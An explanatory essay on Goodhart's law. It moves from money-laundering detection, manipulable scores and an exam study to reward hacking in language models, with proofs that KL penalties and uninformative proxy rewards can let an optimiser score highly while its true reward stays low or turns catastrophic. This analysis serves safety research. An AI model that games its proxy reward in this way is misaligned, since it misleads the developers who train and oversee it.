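Their alternative rewards banks for early and accurate warnings. Each period, a bank reports the probability that a transaction is illicit. When investigators eventually establish the truth, the bank receives credit for every earlier report:

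credit for one report = γ^k × value of the case × (1 − (report − outcome)²)

Here k is the number of periods between the report and the confirmation, the outcome is 1 for an illicit transaction and 0 for a legitimate one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the regulator chooses. In a case worth 1, if γ is 0.9, a bank that reported a probability of 1 for five periods earns 3.69, and a bank that reported 0 until the last period earns 0.9. If γ is 0.5, the two banks earn 0.97 and 0.5. A high γ makes it much more worthwhile to report a high probability early.

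The squared term discourages banks from misstating the probability. A bank that believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 if it reports 0.7, and 0.77 if it reports 0.56. Any other report lowers its expected score by the square of the difference between that report and 0.7. Banks are tempted to understate their suspicions because investigations are expensive and customers dislike delays and frozen accounts. The "backfiring mandate" of the title refers to this problem. In the model, when competition is intense, banks that pool their information without a reward for accurate reports can end up detecting less than if each had worked alone.

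### What early action changes

Ni and colleagues argue that if the regulator commits in advance to acting on early signals, launderers will expect it to catch a new scheme before the scheme has paid for itself, and many won't bother to adapt. Their proof relies instead on a long memory, which is slightly different because a regulator with a long memory could still be slow to act. When γ is 0.9, the latest period makes up only a tenth of an account's suspicion score, so a launderer has to behave differently for a long time, at a cost, before the score changes much. A long memory also seems to offer little protection against a launderer who opens a new account with no history.

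They show that the loss from adaptation is at most roughly proportional to

delay before launderers can respond × number of periods × (1 − γ)²

Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the upper bound on regret 25 times smaller. For any fixed γ below 1, though, the bound still grows in proportion to time, as the regret from a fixed threshold does. The proven advantage is therefore mainly that losses build up much more slowly, unless the regulator keeps moving γ closer to 1.

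Ni and colleagues illustrated the theory with 1.4 million synthetic bank transactions covering ten days. They trained the detection system on the first eight days and let a simulated launderer respond on the last two.

| Policy | Number of parts per transfer | Transfers made, relative to normal | Launderer's cost of adapting | Fall in detection performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 2.3 | 65 per cent | 1.81 | 13.7 per cent |
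| Early warnings rewarded, γ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 78 per cent | 0.54 | 3.9 per cent |
| Early warnings rewarded, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 | 91 per cent | 0.05 | 1.2 per cent |

The launderer spent over thirty times as much on evading the fixed threshold as on evading the policy with the longest memory, presumably because evasion was worthwhile only against the fixed threshold. But two days of invented transactions can't show what happens over years. The launderer could also only split transfers and make fewer of them, and the researchers chose the formula for its costs.

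Early action can still leave time to gather evidence before freezing an account. In another of their simulations, a policy that immediately froze everything suspicious prevented 49 per cent of the illicit losses. A policy that kept a record of each account's most suspicious transactions, and took about a day longer to act, prevented 79 per cent. Freezing an account immediately cut off evidence of who else was sending it money, which was needed to find the rest of the network.

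## How much an indicator can tell about a goal

A launderer who splits a large transfer into small ones makes the bank's suspicion score less useful for finding launderers. This loss can be expressed as a drop in mutual information, the amount by which learning an indicator reduces uncertainty about a goal. Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

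Suppose half of a lender's applicants would repay. A score that identified them perfectly would supply 1 bit per applicant. A score that was right 90 per cent of the time would supply 0.53 bits, one that was right 75 per cent of the time 0.19 bits, and one that was right half the time nothing. If the indicator and the goal both follow normal distributions and their sum does too, whatever the weights, then

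mutual information = −½ × log₂(1 − correlation²)

An indicator made of equal parts goal and noise has a correlation of 0.71 with the goal, and so supplies half a bit.

### Skill at gaming

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how the information in a score changes when people have more to gain from a good one. Its strategic agents differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond that. An observer who sees a high score can't tell how much of it comes from each. As the stakes rise, the score becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

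A score can become less informative when more people use it to make decisions. If landlords started using credit scores, borrowers would have more reason to manipulate their scores, and lenders would learn less from them.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, turned this into a problem for whoever designs the score. In their model

observed action = natural action + m × weight × gaming ability

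where the weight is how strongly the designer's decision depends on the observed action, and m is how easy the data are to manipulate. For a search engine, the natural action might be a website's relevance, and gaming ability its owner's skill at search engine optimisation. The designer wants to match each decision to the natural action. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the designer could simply subtract the manipulation, as in the simplest correction of a lending score. Information disappears because people differ.

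The table covers the case where m is 1 and the two traits are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The column in bits also assumes normal distributions.

| Weight on the data | Correlation with natural action | Correlation with gaming ability | Bits about natural action | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | unlimited | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
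| 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The data are perfect at a weight of 0 only because the designer ignores them. A designer who estimated the weight from clean data would choose 1 and, once people responded, do no better than by ignoring the data. Repeated refitting could settle at 0.68, which is the best weight for the data that result from using it, but a weight of 0.59 gives a smaller error.

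Lowering the weight from 0.68 by 0.01 adds only about 0.0004 to the error, because the designer no longer makes the best use of the data. But it also reduces manipulation, and the better data lower the error by about 0.0064. The designer should keep lowering the weight until a further reduction would add as much error as it removes.

As with a published lending score, this works only if the designer keeps to the lower weight. With the weight at 0.59, the data would justify raising it to 0.74. That change would cut the error to 0.26 if people didn't respond to it, but the error rises to 0.37 once they do.

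Commitment reduces the error by only 9 per cent here. When the two traits are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least about 79 per cent of the refitted one, however easy manipulation is. The gain can be much larger when good agents game less than bad ones, as may be true of online sellers if those who buy reviews also skimp on quality. The best weight can then exceed the one estimated from clean data, though it is still below any positive weight at which refitting would settle. Frankel and Kartik note that rules more complicated than a single weight can typically do better.

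Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) deals with scores that combine several features. A credit score, for example, includes the utilisation rate, the share of their credit limit that people use. A consumer can lower this rate by spreading purchases across more cards, without becoming any less likely to default. According to Frankel and Kartik, Ball found that under certain conditions a designer who can commit should respond less to every feature than refitting would suggest. Ball also considers a scoring company that chooses the formula but leaves the decisions to lenders. Shrinking the whole score would then achieve nothing, because lenders could scale it up again. The company can still change the features' relative weights, and a lender who sees only the total can't undo that.

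### An exam that became more informative

The advice to give manipulable data less weight assumes that the designer doesn't care about gaming ability. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, found a case where that assumption was probably false. Brazil's government used a national exam, the ENEM, to measure the quality of high schools. Between 2009 and 2017, selective federal universities switched to it from their own entrance exams, some much earlier than others. Similar pupils in different states therefore took the same exam, but only some were using it to compete for a place at a top local university.

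When the universities adopted the exam, the gap in average scores between private and public school pupils grew by about 10 per cent. This looks like gaming, because private schools often teach to the test. But the scores also became better predictors of who would stay at college and graduate, with correlations rising by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. A correlation of 0.30, for example, would rise to between 0.33 and 0.39. The improvement also appeared among students on the same programmes, so it wasn't only because the scores had sent students to different ones.

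Private school pupils improved on a wide range of skills and tended to improve most on those that best predicted success at college. Preparing for the exam seems to have either taught them something useful or revealed who was good at learning. Some pupils may also have made little effort when the exam didn't matter to them. Reyes and colleagues couldn't tell whether the scores had become better at predicting earnings, because their wage data came from too early in the students' careers.

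This is consistent with the theory of muddled information, which predicts only that scores will reveal less about how pupils would have done with nothing at stake. But universities want to know who will do well at university. Frankel and Kartik show that their advice can reverse, so that the data should get more weight, if the designer cares enough about gaming ability. A university that gives scores more weight must also accept a wider gap between rich and poor applicants.

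### Extreme errors

An indicator can also become less informative when nobody responds to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model selection alone. They write

indicator = goal + discrepancy

and ask what happens to the goal as someone selects only cases with higher and higher readings. The cases might be job applicants, research papers or versions of a program, and none of them changes in response. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four results.

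| Form of the law | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| None | Indicator and goal stay positively correlated among the selected cases, and the expected goal rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation shrinks to zero, but the expected goal still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

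The terms "weak" and "strong" can mislead, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper, from 2024, defines them by correlation. The law is weak in that paper if the correlation among the selected cases is near zero, and strong if it is negative. Some cases that are strong by this definition are only weak by the later one.

The tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer, largely determines which form applies. Normal errors have a light tail, so very large ones practically never happen. Under a power law, which has a heavy tail, they are rare but not negligible. If the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, for instance, errors above 20 are one-eighth as common as errors above 10. Exponential errors lie in between.

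Suppose the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and all three kinds of error have the same standard deviation, 0.087. The correlation between indicator and goal is then 0.96 in every case, so an analyst who looked only at the correlation would think the three indicators were equally good.

| Cases selected | Expected goal, normal errors | Expected goal, exponential errors | Expected goal, power-law errors |
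|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 5 per cent | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 1.2 million | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

When an indicator's errors follow a normal distribution, selecting more strictly on the indicator keeps helping. With exponential errors, stricter selection stops helping but does no harm. With power-law errors, picking the case that scores best out of a million is hardly better than choosing at random.

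In the last row, the power-law indicator has to reach 11. A case with the best possible goal, 1, needs an error of at least 10, and a case with the worst, 0, needs an error of at least 11. Errors above 10 are only a third more common than errors above 11, so the reading mostly identifies cases with enormous errors and gives almost no information about the goal. This is the strong form by the 2024 definition, because the correlation becomes negative among the selected cases, but the weak form by the later definition, because the expected goal returns to its average and not to its minimum.

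A heavy tail is harmless if it belongs to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between indicator and goal among the selected cases approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. An extremely high reading is then almost certainly the result of an extremely high goal value. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, but this may require very strict selection. In one of their examples, the correlation turned negative only when they selected about 1 case in 4 million.

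They also warn, based on their results for power-law errors, that selecting a smaller fraction of cases than √(1/correlation² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. This is only a rough guide. In the example above, the limit is 30 per cent, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising until selection narrows to about the top 8 per cent.

### When errors depend on the goal

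These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is often doubtful. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption in two cases. If both quantities are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, Goodhart's law stays benign whatever the correlation between them.

In the other case, the goal is exponential and the discrepancy follows a power law, and large errors occur mainly when the goal is low. Selecting for high readings then selects for low goals, and the expected goal falls to its minimum of 0. This is the strong form by either definition. The expected goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, because in this model a lighter tail means that only a very low goal can produce a large error. If the selected readings are above 10, the expected goal is about 1/100 when the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and about 1/10,000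 when the chance is 1/x⁴.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case, in which the expected goal falls without limit. The errors have heavier tails where the goal is worse, but the usual statistical checks would not detect this because the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation program whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes. The indicator was the user's predicted satisfaction over 100 rounds, and it underestimated how far the suggestions would shift the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the indicator had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, while the version the indicator ranked first scored 986. They don't regard this simple example as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a program that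 alters its surroundings can produce extreme errors that a test on fixed data would miss.

### Penalties for leaving a base model

Developers often try to prevent reward hacking in language models by penalising a model in training for departing from the base model it started as. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

log₂(probability of an answer under the new model / its probability under the base model)

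over the answers that the new model gives. Doubling the probability of one answer adds little to the penalty if the answer is still rare.

Thomas Kwa and co-authors proved in 2024 that a penalty may not be enough to prevent a low true reward. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary, if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward.

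Suppose, as a made-up example, that the reward for a base model's answer is too high by more than x with probability 1/x³. Errors above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. A new model that gives such an answer once in every 1,000, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average proxy reward by about 1,000 with a penalty of only 0.05 bits. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same increase would carry a penalty of nearly a million bits.

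The new model isn't necessarily dangerous, because 999 in 1,000 of its answers are as good as before. But training can look like a huge success while the true reward hardly improves. This problem would be more serious if the rare answers were very harmful. The result also concerns which models exist, not which ones training will find. An overrated answer that comes up once in 10¹⁸ attempts may never appear in training.

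In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from the mathematics of tails. They argue that the gap between what developers want and what they train for is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder result, so the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they want a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

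That is a reasonable case for caution, but the theorems don't establish that the strong form is the usual one. The strong form requires heavy tails or an unlucky dependence, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of real discrepancies, which are needed to know how common those conditions are. The breaking point can sometimes be located. Karwowski and colleagues' rule for stopping training early finds a safe point if the designer has a reliable limit on how wrong the proxy is, though getting that limit may be the hardest part.

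### How many bits a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy reward must reveal about the true reward before a highly capable agent can safely pursue it. Their agent knows exactly how its surroundings work and chooses whatever plan earns the most proxy reward. Unlike Frankel and Kartik's borrowers, it doesn't try to mislead anyone who is judging it. But it does more than select from existing cases, because it can bring about outcomes nobody has seen before.

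The proxy depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent reaches them, which is what Marklund and colleagues mean by "consequentialist". The designer fixes it before the agent learns about its surroundings. Under conditions discussed below, they prove that if the agent's average true reward is to reach a safety threshold s, then

mutual information between proxy and true reward ≥ D / a

D = s × log₂(s / b) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s) / (1 − b))

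True rewards run from −1 to 1. The baseline b is the average true reward a capable agent would get by pursuing the best reward unrelated to what the designer wants, plus half the standard deviation. The attainability a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the surroundings it might face. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. D is again the KL divergence, here between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities s and b.

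The threshold must lie between b and what the designer could get from an agent that knows nothing. A robot controlled by random numbers will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursued a random reward might rearrange the world to get it. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect b to be near zero, and an ignorant agent to be much safer than a competent one that pursues the wrong goal.

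With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01,

D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33

If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits of information about the true reward.

Suppose you are writing instructions for a driver who has to book a hotel but may end up in any of a million towns. Only 1 hotel in 100 is acceptable, and you can't tell a hotel's quality from its name. Identifying an acceptable hotel every time would take log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits per town, and getting it right half the time would take 2.33 bits. Because you don't know where the driver will be, your instructions have to cover every town, so even being right half the time takes 2.33 million bits, although the driver can visit only one town.

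| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 5.6 million bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.2 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |

Attainability matters most, because the baseline enters only through a logarithm. Storing 2.3 million bits takes only about 290 kilobytes, but a designer who could only compare pairs of outcomes would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, since each supplies at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues believe that the true requirement is prohibitive. They suggest that, for a program that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures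 are illustrations, not measurements.

The bound is also only a minimum, so a proxy with enough bits may still be unsafe. Marklund and colleagues call any average below the threshold catastrophic, but the designer can set the threshold anywhere in the permitted range, so missing it needn't be a disaster in the everyday sense.

### Do similar outcomes stand or fall together?

The bound's least realistic condition is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. An engineer who knows that a two-hour blackout is bad doesn't need separate instructions about a blackout of two hours and one minute. A few general rules might cover a vast number of outcomes, and the bound doesn't allow for that.

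Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes in the same group all have the same reward and different groups remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance that a capable agent could bring about some outcome in a given group. They argue that this may not help much, because if similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, a group is no more attainable than one of its members. The minimum is then still 2.33 million bits.

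That argument depends heavily on the assumption about similar outcomes. Suppose instead that each group contains a million outcomes, and that each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63 per cent, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits. Reality presumably lies between these extremes. If a storm rules out one way of keeping the power on, it will probably rule out some of the others too, but not all. Until somebody can estimate how strongly the attainability of similar outcomes is correlated, the theorem can't show whether a safe reward is impractical for a real system.

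Another condition is that the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve, so good outcomes are neither easier nor harder to bring about than bad ones. The designer also cannot correct the proxy. Marklund and colleagues think that updating it as the agent works would reduce the burden, because the designer could react to what the agent does and the agent could ask when unsure. They leave the question of when this would avoid catastrophe to later work.

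### A little optimisation

Even a very uninformative proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from a mixture of plans chosen in ignorance and pays a KL penalty for departing from it. It chooses each plan with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. They prove that for any limit on information above zero, however small, some proxy and some positive λ do better on average than ignorance. The one requirement is that some of the starting plans may turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law.

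For example, suppose an agent starts with 100,001 equally likely plans. Half of the first 100,000 have a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1, and the other half have a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. The last plan is a disaster, with a true reward of −1, but its proxy reward is 10.

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of choosing the disastrous plan | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
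| 0 | 0.001 per cent | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 per cent | 0.52 |
| 1 | 11 per cent | 0.38 |
| 2 | 99.9 per cent | −1.00 |

The proxy is wrong about only one of the 100,001 plans. Gentle pressure gives a small improvement, but a little over three times as much makes the disaster almost certain. The theorem proves that a useful setting exists, but it doesn't identify that setting or guarantee a large gain. In this example, most of the benefit would be gone before anything looked alarming, because even at λ = 1 the agent chooses an ordinary plan 89 per cent of the time.

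Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective that the AI industry's current methods produce. It is less clear whether the results apply to the systems trained with those methods. Developers often stop training early and then release a model that no longer learns. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising any reward while people use it, but some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues do not settle when such a model is safe.
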